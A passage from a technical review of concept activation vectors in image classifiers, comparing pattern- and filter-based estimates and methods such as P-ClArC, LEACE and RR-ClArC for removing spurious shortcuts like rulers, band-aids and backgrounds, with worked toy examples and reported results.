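which is about 39° off. The average picture with water contains more waterbirds than the average picture without it, so the difference between the averages is partly a difference between birds. Suppressing this direction would remove some of the core feature along with the background.

The actual Waterbirds training counts give a similar result. Waterbirds make up 85% of the images with water and 1.6% of the images with land, so the pattern-CAV is (0.84, 1), about 40° off.

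The filter-CAV does better here because the second activation already gives the background exactly, so the classifier can ignore the first and find (0, 1). Neither estimator is always safer, because unrelated noise distorts the filter-CAV and a correlated class distorts the pattern-CAV.

The remedy for the pattern-CAV is to compute it from images of a single class, with and without the artifact. If all the images show waterbirds, y is constant, so its covariance with t is zero and the pattern-CAV is (0, 1). Dreyer and colleagues used only the class that contained the artifact throughout. For the bone-age task, they compared brightened and ordinary X-rays of children from the same age group.

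With this choice, one of the two averages would be based on only 56 images, because only 56 of the 1,113 waterbirds in the training set are on land. If the artifact and the class were perfectly correlated, each class would contain only one kind of image and the calculation would be impossible.

Using images from only one class also leaves in place any correlations between the concept and other features. If doctors mostly put a ruler next to large moles, a "ruler" CAV computed from melanoma images will include some of the direction for mole size. The CAV could still look correct, because the images with the highest scores would contain rulers.

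### Testing CAVs against a known direction

To check a CAV, a researcher needs to know the true direction. For an artificial artifact, there is a simple way to measure it: add the artifact to an image x to make x̃, and record the change in activations,

Δa(x) = a(x̃) − a(x)

Dreyer and colleagues compared CAVs with this change in two ways. The sample-wise alignment is the cosine between the CAV and Δa(x), averaged over images. The overall alignment is the cosine between the CAV and the average of Δa(x). They used three artifacts: brightness in hand X-rays, a timestamp in ordinary photographs, and a barely visible message written into the least significant bits of the pixels in skin-lesion images.

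On VGG-16, the pattern-CAVs had an overall alignment of more than 90%, while CAVs from SVMs and from ridge, lasso and logistic regression stayed below 60%. Sample-wise alignment was lower for every method, but it was often twice as high for the pattern-CAVs as for the others. Some of the low values occur because a black timestamp on a dark background barely changes the image. The ranking was similar on ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0.

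The difference was mostly not visible in the heatmaps of a(x) · h that Dreyer and colleagues computed. For the three artificial artifacts, all types of CAV highlighted the artifact about equally well. The SVM and ridge versions visibly included parts of the background only for the collars in CelebA.

Pahde and colleagues repeated the comparison at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 (layers that scan an image for local patterns). They put a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images and brightened 20% of the X-rays from one age class. Their third dataset, FunnyBirds, contained computer-generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by one body part. The pattern-CAV was closer to the true direction at every layer on all three datasets. Rescaling the activations improved the filter-CAVs, as expected from the argument about units, but they were still less accurate than the pattern-CAV.

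The neurons with the largest entries in the pattern-CAV for the timestamp responded to timestamps, while several of the neurons with the largest entries in the filter-CAV responded to other things.

A wrong direction can also distort measurements of whether a model uses a concept. In another two-dimensional experiment, Pahde and colleagues built a classifier with weights (1, −1) and a concept with direction (1, 1). Their dot product is zero, so the classifier ignores the concept. The pattern-CAV gave a sensitivity of zero whatever the angle of the noise. The filter-CAV's sensitivity changed with that angle, so it could wrongly indicate that the classifier used the concept.

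They tested the opposite case on the cartoon birds, where a model had to use the defining body part because every other part was random. The distance |TCAV − 0.5| should then be large, with a maximum of 0.5. Pattern-CAVs reached 0.5 on VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, while filter-CAVs stayed below it. On ResNet-18, every method reached 0.5.

However, these artificial tests suit the pattern-CAV well. When a researcher adds an artifact to some images of a class without regard to their other content, the two sets differ on average only by that artifact. The difference between their averages is then a fair estimate of the true change, much as in a randomized trial. This may not hold for real rulers and band-aids, because they are not distributed at random.

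### A classifier can be accurate and still point the wrong way

A developer can't reliably judge a CAV by how well it separates images with the concept from images without it. In the layer-by-layer tests of Pahde and colleagues, the filter-CAVs separated the two sets better than the pattern-CAVs but were less aligned with the true direction.

An accurate concept classifier can still give a very poor estimate of the concept's direction. Bareeva and colleagues trained SVMs on EfficientNet-B0 activations to recognize skin markers in photographs of lesions, and the SVMs classified 100% of the held-out images correctly. But the filter-CAV from an SVM of the same kind had a cosine of 0.06 with the change in activations that adding a skin marker caused, so the two directions were almost at right angles.

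Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, show that a classifier can even do well without having seen the concept. They used a ResNet50 and 148 kinds of object, such as horses, and proceeded as follows:

1. Train a classifier on 50 images with a horse and 50 without.
2. Run it on other images without a horse, and collect 50 that it mistakes for horse images.
3. Train a second classifier to separate those 50 images from the original images without a horse.
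4. Test both classifiers on the same new images, half of them with a horse.

The first classifiers averaged 81% accuracy over the 148 concepts, and the second averaged 74%, although none of the second group's training images contained the concept. The second group must have relied on things that often appear with the concept, as a fence or a meadow might with a horse. The two CAVs for each concept had an average cosine of 0.62. For comparison, the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which are often in the same room, had a cosine of 0.44.

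Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary classifier's accuracy also comes from features that accompany the concept. A CAV for a spurious feature can therefore depend on other spurious features. One reason is that a layer has far more activations than there are training images. All 148 concepts could be separated perfectly in the training set, so many directions fitted the labels equally well, and the training procedure determined which one the classifier learned.

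Filter-CAVs are still useful for deciding whether an image contains a concept. Pahde and colleagues recommend them for this because it depends on a good boundary between the two sets. Bareeva and colleagues used both types in one system, detecting an artifact with SVMs and suppressing it with pattern-CAVs.

### Paired images

A developer who can add the artifact to clean images largely avoids the problem of choosing comparable samples. Each image then appears twice, once with the artifact and once without. The class and most other content are the same in both sets, so subtracting one set's average from the other's cancels them. The pattern-CAV is then the average of the changes Δa(x), up to a factor of ½.

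Bareeva and colleagues compared this with the usual method of taking images from the dataset. On FunnyBirds, they rendered 1,000 images with a green box near the bird and 1,000 without. For the skin lesions in ISIC2019, they cut real artifacts out of photographs with the help of heatmaps and blended them into 1,000 clean images from the associated classes. The artifacts were bright reflections, band-aids and skin markers. The table gives the average cosine between each CAV and the change in activations when the artifact is added:

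| Network and artifact | Pairs, pattern | Pairs, filter | Dataset, pattern | Dataset, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, green box | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| ResNet18, reflection | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| ResNet18, band-aid | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| VGG16, reflection | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| EfficientNet-B0, reflection | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| EfficientNet-B0, band-aid | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
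| EfficientNet-B0, skin marker | 0.44 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.06 |

With pairs, the pattern-CAV was clearly better in every case. This is partly due to the test itself, because the pattern-CAV averages the same kind of change it is compared with. Its cosine falls below 1 mainly because adding an artifact affects different images differently. For band-aids on ResNet18, its cosine with the individual changes was only 0.41, so one direction may describe the concept poorly.

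The columns for ordinary dataset images are more relevant to a developer who can't make pairs. On VGG16, the pattern-CAV was still better. On EfficientNet-B0, it was worse than the filter-CAV for reflections and pointed in a useless direction for band-aids and skin markers. The choice of samples may be part of the reason. All three artifacts are strongly correlated with particular classes, and Bareeva and colleagues say they drew the comparison images from the dataset's artifact-free images but don't mention restricting them to the same class.

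Pairs have their own problems. The green box can cover the bird's beak, so the change in activations includes the loss of a beak. Bareeva and colleagues expect this effect to shrink over a large set of pairs. It will if the box covers something different each time, but any effect common to all the pairs will remain in the average. Some spurious features are also hard to add to an existing image. A line of code can add a timestamp or change the brightness, but the many small traces that identify a hospital would be difficult to reproduce.

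### Choosing the layer

A CAV belongs to one layer, so the developer has to choose where to compute it. Early layers tend to encode simple properties, such as colors and edges, and later layers tend to encode more abstract concepts, such as band-aids. Dreyer and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer for all their networks because concepts are most likely to be separate there, but they note that this may not always be the best choice.

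In VGG-16, Pahde and colleagues corrected for the artificial timestamp and brightness artifacts after the 11th of the 13 convolutional layers, and for real band-aids after the 12th. When they tried every layer with the two artificial artifacts, pattern-CAVs led to higher biased accuracy than filter-CAVs in the layers near the output. But correcting at a late layer leaves less of the network to retrain, which matters if the artifact strongly influences the model.

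A convolutional layer produces a grid of numbers for each of its filters, with one number per position in the image. Dreyer and colleagues kept only the largest number in each grid, so a layer with 512 filters gives 512 activations. This leaves far fewer entries of the CAV to estimate, and a ruler has roughly the same effect wherever it lies in the image, but the information about its position is lost.

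If the artifact can be added to images, a developer can measure Δa(x) at several layers and compare it with the CAV at each. Without such images, the developer can only check how well the concept can be detected at each layer, which does not guarantee that the CAV's direction is accurate.

### Concepts with few labelled images

Sometimes only a handful of images show the concept. *LG-CAV* (Huang, Song and colleagues) supplements them with a written description of the concept, using CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image.

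CLIP represents texts and images as directions in its own activation space, so its direction for "ruler" can't simply be copied into another network. The method transfers it through a set of ordinary unlabelled images, called probe images:

1. Compute the cosine between CLIP's representation of the description and its representation of each probe image. Call this c(x).
2. Compute the cosine between the CAV and the target network's activations for the same image, cos(h, a(x)).
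3. Adjust the CAV to minimize the average of (cos(h, a(x)) − c(x))² over the probe images.

The CAV then gives high scores to images that CLIP matches to the description and low scores to the rest. When some labelled images are available, the method adds this loss to the loss of an ordinary classifier.

On its own, this did slightly worse than an ordinary filter-CAV. Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch of scale, since typical cosines differ between CLIP and the target network. They therefore rescale CLIP's values to the mean μ and standard deviation σ found in the target network:

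c′(x) = (c(x) − μ_CLIP) / σ_CLIP × σ_target + μ_target

Suppose CLIP's cosines average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the target's cosines average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10. A CLIP cosine of 0.24 is two standard deviations above average, so it becomes 0.80. The full method also averages several wordings of the description and gives more weight to probe images whose similarity to the labelled examples is consistent.

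Huang and colleagues tested the new method on 468 visual concepts with 10 positive and 10 negative images each, and 1,000 probe images. On ResNet-18, the ordinary filter-CAV recognized the concept in new images with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the plain version of the new method. Rescaling raised the new method's accuracy to 74.9%, and the full method reached 77.5%. The ranking was the same on the eight other networks.

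These results show better recognition, which is weak evidence of a better direction. The same paper also measures the cosine between a CAV and the gradient of a class with a related name, which the full method increased about fourfold on ResNet-18. This increase is desirable when the concept is a core feature, but when it is spurious, a CAV that points partly towards the class may have the same fault as the (0.8, 1) direction for the background. CLIP could introduce this fault if its representation of "water" also matches pictures of ducks.

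## Removing a concept direction from activations

The most direct way to use a CAV is to overwrite the activations' value along it. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, by Anders, Weber and colleagues, introduced two such corrections. The first sets the value to that of a typical clean sample, and the second sets it to that of a typical sample with the artifact and then retrains the head.

### Projection with P-ClArC

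Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC) needs a CAV v, scaled to length 1, and the average activations z of samples without the artifact. It replaces the activations a of every input with

a′ = a − v vᵀ(a − z)

The dot product vᵀ(a − z) measures how far the input lies from the average clean sample along the CAV, v. Subtracting v times this number gives every input the same value along v as the average clean sample and leaves the components perpendicular to v unchanged.

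For example, let a = (3, 2), z = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Then a − z = (2, 2), its dot product with v is 2, and a′ = (3, 2) − 2 × (0, 1) = (3, 0). The first activation stays at 3, although its clean average is 1, because only the component of z along v affects the result.

The developer inserts this step between the chosen layer and the head. Bareeva and colleagues, for instance, put it after the last convolutional layer. The network needs no training, because v and z come from labelled activations and all its weights stay as they were. If the head starts with a linear layer, the developer can even build the projection into that layer. With weights w and constant b,

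w · a′ + b = (w − (w · v)v) · a + (w · v)(v · z) + b

The new weights have no component along v. In the toy bird classifier, the weights (1, 2) become (1, 0). Delzer and Bender chose P-ClArC for their comparison of correction methods partly because it takes little computation.

The head doesn't adapt, so the fixed value along v has to suit it. For an artifact such as a timestamp, the clean average is a natural choice because clean images then pass through nearly unchanged. For a background, the clean average can fail badly. If "without the concept" means birds on land, projection sets the toy classifier's spurious number to −1 for every image. The score becomes core − 2, which is negative for both kinds of bird, so the model classifies every bird as a landbird. A value of 0, halfway between land and water, gives the right answer in all four groups. Anders and colleagues mention a similar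 option, averaging over samples with and without the artifact.

### Several artifacts at once

A model may rely on rulers, band-aids and skin markers together. Projecting out their CAVs one after another works only if the CAVs are at right angles to each other, because otherwise a later step can undo part of an earlier one.

Suppose v₁ = (1, 0, 0), v₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), a = (5, 5, 7) and the clean average is zero. Removing v₁ gives (0, 5, 7). Then removing v₂ gives (−2.4, 1.8, 7), so the value along v₁ is no longer zero. Computing both amounts from the original activations and subtracting them together also fails. It gives (−4.2, −0.6, 7), because it subtracts the overlap twice.

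Bareeva and colleagues therefore treat the CAVs as a subspace, meaning all the directions that combinations of them can reach. They look for the point closest to a that has the clean value along every CAV. With the CAVs as the columns of a matrix V, the solution is

a′ = a − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(a − z)

where z is now the average over samples that contain none of the artifacts. The matrix VᵀV holds the dot products between the CAVs, and its inverse corrects for their overlap. In the example, the formula subtracts 1.25v₁ + 6.25v₂ = (5, 5, 0), which leaves (0, 0, 7). Both artifacts are gone and the third activation is intact. The price is that each additional CAV usually removes another dimension, along with anything else that the network stores there.

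### Spreading the artifact with A-ClArC

Augmentative Class Artifact Compensation (A-ClArC) adds the artifact to samples that lack it. The formula is the same, except that z is the average over samples with the artifact. The developer applies it while training the head further, and freezes the earlier layers so that the CAV stays valid. One reason to add an artifact instead of removing it is that an opaque watermark destroys the pixels under it, and adding a watermark is easier than reconstructing those pixels.

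If A-ClArC moved every training sample this way, the value along v would be constant and couldn't help tell classes apart, so the head would have to use other features to reduce its loss. The original algorithm moves each sample only with a chosen probability, which weakens the correlation without eliminating it. Suppose two classes are equally common and the artifact appears in 20% of one and never in the other. Before the change, every sample with the artifact belongs to the first class. If the algorithm moves each sample with probability 0.5, the artifact's value appears in 60% of the first class and 50% of the second. A sample with that value then has a 60/110, or about 55%, chance of belonging to the first class.

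A-ClArC takes longer than projection (P-ClArC) but lets the head learn to use other features. Anders and colleagues argue that P-ClArC gives a fairer estimate of how well the model generalizes but cannot improve generalization, because the weights never adapt. The second claim seems too pessimistic if the head already uses the core features but the shortcut overrides them. For example, projection greatly raised accuracy on biased test data in Dreyer and colleagues' bone-age task.

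### The original experiments

Anders and colleagues first tested both methods on handwritten digits. They trained ten networks, each with a distinctive color added to 20% of the images of a different digit. All the networks were about 99% accurate on test images with the same share of color. When every test image was colored, some networks lost little accuracy, while others fell to about 10% because they assigned nearly every image to the digit associated with the color. Further training with 20% of images colored across all digits brought every network close to its ordinary accuracy.

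That version of A-ClArC changed the pixels directly. For P-ClArC, Anders and colleagues used filter-CAVs from SVMs. On fully colored images, projection raised average accuracy, but the benefit varied widely between digits. Networks performed considerably worse when a random direction was projected out than with no projection, so the CAVs contained useful information about color.

They then tested A-ClArC on artifacts that SpRAy had found in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some pictures of jigsaw puzzles had a digital puzzle-piece pattern laid over them, and some of stoles showed the same kind of mannequin head. They fine-tuned a VGG-16 network on 100 of the classes, with and without A-ClArC. When they pasted the puzzle pattern into every test image, the ordinary network's accuracy dropped sharply, while A-ClArC brought it back to about 50%. A-ClArC made no visible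 difference for a small watermark in the corner of carton pictures, probably because the watermark had little influence to begin with.

Many artifacts are hard to paste into a photograph. For these, Anders and colleagues added the CAV to the activations and checked whether the corrected model withstood the change. The table shows this test for P-ClArC on skin lesions, where colorful band-aids appeared only beside benign moles. The numbers are average predicted probabilities over the training images:

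| Layer and class | Original | CAV added | CAV added, then P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, true class | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Input, benign mole | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Layer 4, true class | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Layer 4, benign mole | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Layer 10, true class | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| Layer 10, benign mole | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The recovery in the last column is weak evidence that the correction works. P-ClArC sets the value along v to a constant, so it cancels anything added along v, whatever v represents. At the input layer, for example, adding the CAV made "benign mole" less likely, so the direction is unlikely to have represented the band-aids. Projection still recovered most of the lost probability.

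In the third column, adding the CAV at layers 4 and 10 pushed predictions towards "benign mole", as expected if the CAV represents band-aids. Heatmaps supported this for layer 10, where the correction moved relevance from the band-aids to the moles. At layer 4, the correction often took relevance away from the moles too. On ImageNet, simple artifacts such as a border around the picture were easier to remove at layer 4, while complex ones such as mannequin heads were easier to remove at layer 10.

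For one ImageNet artifact, rounded image corners, the CAV also captured a core feature, the stole. Every stole picture with rounded corners showed the same person in the same blue stole, so the examples gave no way to distinguish the corners from the stole. Projection correctly removed relevance from the corners at layer 4, but at layer 10 it removed relevance mainly from the stole.

The last experiment used Adience, a collection of face photographs in which shirt collars were common among men and rare among women. A VGG-16 classified gender with 94% accuracy. Anders and colleagues computed the collar CAV from pictures of men only. At layer 10, adding the CAV raised the average probability of "male" from 0.51 to 0.94, and projection then reduced it to 0.40, well below its original value. They suggest that the model may have relied heavily on collars, or that the CAV may also have contained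 valid features of male faces. The heatmaps suggest that the CAV contained more than collars, since it also responded to uncovered ears. In pictures of women, it sometimes responded to long hair or a pearl necklace as if they were collars.

Projection at layer 10 corrected 3.1% of the errors on women and spoiled 0.9% of the correct answers. Correct answers were far more common than errors, so the second percentage applies to many more pictures. If 940 of 1,000 women were classified correctly at first, projection would fix about 2 pictures and spoil about 8. For men, it corrected 8.4% of the errors and spoiled 0.4% of the correct answers. Overall accuracy fell. Some of the drop was expected, because the removed shortcut also worked on the test set, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

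### Iterative nullspace projection

A related line of work, which began with text, aims to remove a protected attribute, such as gender, from the vectors that represent words or documents, so that no linear classifier trained on them can use it. This is a stronger goal than correcting a single model.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

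1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of directions to which its weights don't respond.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations, and repeat until no classifier does better than chance.

One round of removal is usually not enough because several directions can each carry information about the concept. In the earlier example, the activations are (t + n, n), where t is the concept and n is unrelated, and the best classifier has weights (1, −1). Removing that direction turns both activations into n + t/2. Each still averages +½ over examples with the concept and −½ over examples without it, so a second classifier can still detect the concept. The second round removes the direction (1, 1), which leaves (0, 0). This eliminates the concept but also n, which might have been a core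 feature.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that a single projection can be enough to remove a concept. Their mean projection removes the direction between the average representations of the two groups, which is the direction of the pattern-CAV. In the example, that direction is (1, 0), and removing it leaves (0, n). When they removed gender from word representations, mean projection prevented linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did. It also disturbed the other relations between words less, as measured by which words remained nearest neighbors, though INLP scored better on one test of biased word associations.

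### LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived the smallest change that hides a concept from all linear classifiers. The name stands for "least-squares concept erasure". Let d be the covariance of each activation with the concept label, Σ the covariance matrix of the activations and μ their average. For a yes-or-no concept, and if Σ has an inverse, the general formula reduces to

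a′ = a − d (g · (a − μ)), where g = Σ⁻¹d / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

The vector d points in the direction of the pattern-CAV, while g points in the direction of the weights from an ordinary linear regression, which makes it a filter-CAV. LEACE uses g to measure how much of the concept an input contains and d as the direction to subtract, whereas P-ClArC uses a single vector for both.

In the example, d = (1, 0) and g = (1, −1). The filter measures g · a = t, and subtracting t × (1, 0) gives (n, n). The methods compare as follows:

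| Method | Activations afterwards | Can a linear classifier find the concept? |
|---|---|---|
| None | (t + n, n) | yes |
| INLP, one round | (n + t/2, n + t/2) | yes |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | no |
| Mean projection | (0, n) | no |
| LEACE | (n, n) | no |

Mean projection keeps n in one activation but deletes it from the other, where the head may expect it. LEACE subtracts only the concept.

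Belrose and colleagues call the result linear guardedness, meaning that no linear classifier can predict the concept with lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, including the usual training losses. They prove that this holds exactly when the average activations are the same with and without the concept. By Jensen's inequality, a linear classifier's expected loss is at least what it would be if each input were replaced by its group's average. If the averages are equal, the classifier would then receive the same input every time and could do no better than a constant guess. Of all the affine maps (linear maps plus a constant) that make the averages equal, LEACE changes the activations least in mean squared distance.

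### What LEACE does not guarantee

A concept can still be detectable when activations have the same average with and without it. Suppose an activation is +2 or −2 equally often with the concept, and +1 or −1 equally often without it. Both averages are 0, so the activation is linearly guarded, but its absolute value always shows whether the concept is present. A head with several layers could learn to use this. *Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to remove such information by replacing INLP's linear classifiers with neural networks and following their gradients. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it is infeasible to hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

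*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can retain some information about the concept if we judge it by AUC instead of a convex loss. Suppose the score is +1 for three quarters of the inputs with the concept, −3 for the other quarter, and 0 for all inputs without the concept. Both groups average 0, but the score ranks a random input with the concept above a random input without it 75% of the time.

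The guarantee also doesn't cover the model's task, which matters for spurious features because they are correlated with the class. In the version of the bird classifier where the bird y and the background t have a correlation of 0.8, LEACE turns (y, t) into (y − 0.8t, 0). It has to change the bird's number because the kind of bird also predicts the background. The sign is still right for every bird, but a waterbird on water now scores 0.2, while a waterbird on land scores 1.8. A little noise could push the most common pictures, where the bird matches its background, across the boundary. A variant called SPLINCE, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also covers, hides the concept while preserving the covariance between the activations and the task label.

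Belrose and colleagues measured how erasing gender affected a real task, predicting people's professions from short biographies. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Their measure of the gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly identified a profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap grew back to 0.158. Linear guardedness therefore did not prevent a new classifier from treating the two groups differently. The lost accuracy is hard to interpret because gender helped predict profession in these data.

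The choice of erasure method can also change what a researcher concludes about a model. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the language model BERT, one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Erasure damaged BERT's predictions most at layer 6 with INLP, but at layer 11 with LEACE.

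They also erased part-of-speech information from the activations at every layer of larger language models. They started with the first layer and recomputed the activations before fitting each subsequent eraser. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method that hides the same linear information but ignores correlations between activations raised the loss to 3.24. Much of the older method's effect therefore came from damage beyond the removal of that information.

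### What these methods assume

All these methods assume a concept is linear, meaning that adding it to an input moves the activations in much the same direction whatever else the input contains. This is plausible for a timestamp in a fixed corner, but less so for band-aids, which vary in color and position and can cover part of a lesion.

They also rely on the developer knowing the direction. INLP and LEACE estimate it from concept labels, as a CAV does, so wrong labels or unrepresentative samples distort their estimates too. LEACE's proof applies to the covariances it is given, which can be inaccurate if only a few dozen images show the concept.

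Finally, other concepts have to be orthogonal to the direction, and in real networks they often aren't. P-ClArC needs them to be geometrically at right angles to v, so that all clean samples have almost the same value along v and projection leaves them almost unchanged. A-ClArC needs the same condition for the samples it moves, although its further training gives the head a chance to compensate. LEACE can preserve a feature whose direction overlaps with the concept's, as it did with n, if the two are uncorrelated in the data. A developer can check the condition for P-ClArC by computing v · a for a set of clean samples. If the values differ widely, the network also uses that direction for other information, which projection will delete.

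## Penalizing the gradient along a concept direction

A gradient penalty retrains the head until its output barely responds to movement along the CAV. It leaves the activations unchanged, whereas P-ClArC overwrites them and keeps the head fixed. Researchers first applied this kind of penalty to gradients with respect to input pixels.

### Penalizing the response to masked pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained networks with an extra loss term for responding to inputs that an expert had marked as irrelevant. For a single image x, their loss is

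task loss + λ Σ_d (A_d × ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k)²

plus an ordinary penalty on large weights. A_d is 1 if the mask covers pixel d and 0 if it doesn't, and p_k is the probability that the model assigns to class k. The derivative, known as the input gradient, gives the rate at which the output changes with pixel d. The extra term is zero if small changes to the masked pixels have no effect on the output.

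The opposite approach is to require large gradients on the relevant pixels. Ross and colleagues decided against it because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be. Also, a model that is confident in its answer should respond little to a small change anywhere.

One test of the penalty used handwritten digits with a gray square in a random corner. The shade of the square encoded the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network was 99.6% accurate on the training images but only 55% accurate on the test images. The same kind of network had a test accuracy of 96% when the images had no squares. Penalizing the response to the squares raised accuracy on the test images with squares to about 96%.

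The method doesn't need a mask for every image. In another experiment, on 5 × 5 images, a rule about the four corner pixels and a rule about three pixels in the top row separated the classes equally well. The network consistently learned the corner rule, but masking the corners in about 5% of the training images made it learn the other one. When every training batch included masked examples, 50 masked images (0.2%) were enough.

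Ross and colleagues also proposed a version for developers who have no masks. It trains one network, marks the inputs with the largest gradients, and trains a second network with a penalty on those inputs. Repeating this produces several models that rely on different features, and an expert can choose among them. On the digits, one repetition restored normal accuracy, though in some cases the last model in the series used the squares again.

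### Why a mask over the whole image fails

Suppose that an image has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂. The core feature is their difference, x₁ − x₂, and the spurious feature is the overall brightness, x₁ + x₂. A model that gives brightness twice the weight of the core feature computes

score = (x₁ − x₂) + 2(x₁ + x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂

Brightness affects both pixels, so the mask has to cover both. To keep the arithmetic simple, take the gradient of the score instead of the log-probabilities. The table compares the mask penalty with a penalty on the brightness direction, h = (1, 1):

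| Model | Gradient | Mask penalty | Direction penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature and brightness | (3, 1) | 3² + 1² = 10 | (3 + 1)² = 16 |
| Core feature only | (1, −1) | 1² + 1² = 2 | (1 − 1)² = 0 |
| Brightness only, small weights | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 | (0.5 + 0.5)² = 1 |

The mask penalty is lowest for the model that relies entirely on the shortcut, because that model has the smallest weights. Ross and colleagues note that a mask over everything encourages small gradients in general. This can help a model generalize, but it doesn't discourage the model from using any particular feature. The direction penalty, by contrast, is zero only for the model that ignores brightness.

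The penalty is applied to activations because some concepts in real photographs don't correspond to a direction in pixel space. "Brighter" is close to one, but "contains a collar" is not, because collars vary in position and color.

### Right Reason ClArC

Dreyer and colleagues replaced the mask with a CAV. They named the method Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), and Dreyer and colleagues published it at a conference in March 2024. It works as follows:

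1. Choose a layer, and compute a CAV h from the activations of images with and without the artifact.
2. Freeze the weights of that layer and of all the layers before it.
3. For a batch of training images, compute the task loss and the penalty (∇head(a(x)) · h)².
4. Adjust the weights of the head to reduce task loss + λ × penalty.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a few epochs (passes through the training data).
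6. Run the procedure with several values of λ, and choose one using validation images (images set aside for such decisions).

The quantity inside the brackets is the concept sensitivity S(x), which the TCAV score also uses. Squaring it makes the penalty positive whether the concept raises or lowers the output.

The toy bird classifier has the gradient (1, 2), so with h = (0, 1) the penalty is 2² = 4. If w is the spurious weight, the penalty is w² and its derivative is 2w = 4. With λ = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and no task loss, one step changes the weight from 2 to

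2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.6

Each further step multiplies the weight by 0.8, giving 1.28, 1.02 and 0.82. After the fourth step, it is smaller than the core weight of 1, so the classifier gets all four groups right.

In practice, the task loss pulls the weight upwards, because using the background still helps on the biased training data. Suppose it pulls with a constant force of 0.4. The two forces balance where 2λw = 0.4, which gives w = 0.2 for λ = 1 and w = 0.02 for λ = 10. A larger λ therefore leaves less of the shortcut but never removes it completely.

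The size of λ means little by itself, because doubling the length of h quadruples the penalty and networks differ in how strongly their outputs respond to their activations. For example, Dreyer and colleagues chose λ = 10⁸ for VGG-16 and λ = 5 × 10¹¹ for EfficientNet-B0 on the same bone-age task.

For a linear head, the penalty by itself changes the weights only along h, so it eventually turns (1, 2) into (1, 0), the same weights that P-ClArC's projection produces. In RR-ClArC, the task loss can adjust the rest of the head at the same time, for instance by increasing the core weight. Unlike P-ClArC, RR-ClArC needs no fixed value for the concept.

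### Why the earlier layers have to stay frozen

If the earlier layers could change, training could reduce the penalty without reducing the model's reliance on the shortcut. Those layers could learn to put core + 2 × spurious into the first activation and 0 into the second. With head weights of (1, 0), the model would then give every bird the same score as before, including the birds it misclassifies. But its sensitivity along h = (0, 1) would be zero, and so would the penalty. Freezing the earlier layers prevents this by keeping the spurious feature in the direction h.

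Freezing also limits the correction, because the head can use only core features that the frozen layers already provide. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that a developer could then train all the layers on clean data.

### Models with several classes

A classifier with k classes produces k scores, and each score has its own sensitivity to the artifact, s₁ to s_k. Computing a separate gradient for each class would be slow when there are many classes. Dreyer and colleagues instead multiply the scores by a list of numbers m, with one entry per class, and compute a single gradient:

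penalty = (∇[m · head(a(x))] · h)² = (Σ_c m_c s_c)²

The simplest choice is to set every entry of m to 1, but then the sensitivities can cancel. If a timestamp raises one class's score at a rate of 2 and lowers another's at the same rate, the sum and the penalty are both 0, even though the timestamp strongly influences which class the model predicts.

Dreyer and colleagues avoid this by randomly setting each entry to +1 or −1 for each image. In the example, equal signs give a penalty of 0, and opposite signs give 4² = 16. Each case occurs half the time, so the average is 8, which equals 2² + (−2)². With any number of classes, the average penalty is Σ s_c², because the products of different classes' sensitivities are added as often as they are subtracted and cancel on average. Random signs therefore penalize every class's sensitivity with only one gradient computation. In tests on VGG-16,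 they worked slightly better than setting every entry to 1.

The list m can also restrict the correction to one class. If the entry for that class is 1 and the rest are 0, only that class's score has to stop responding to the artifact. Projection can't do this because it changes the activations before the head computes any scores.

Dreyer and colleagues also tried the sum of log-probabilities that Ross and colleagues had used. This raised clean accuracy on the bone-age task but failed to remove the shortcut on ImageNet. Replacing the square with an absolute value or a cosine made no clear difference.

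### A small gradient is not proof of a correction

The penalty measures only how the output responds to a very small step along h. The head could be insensitive to small steps from every training image but still respond to the artifact as a whole.

Let t be 0 without the artifact and 1 with it, and suppose that the head adds this amount to the score:

max(0, t − 0.2) − max(0, t − 0.8)

This function is flat around t = 0 and around t = 1, so the penalty is zero for images without the artifact and for images with it. But adding the artifact raises the score from 0 to 0.6. A real head is unlikely to be exactly flat at both points, but any head with more than one layer can have a small penalty and still rely on the artifact to some extent.

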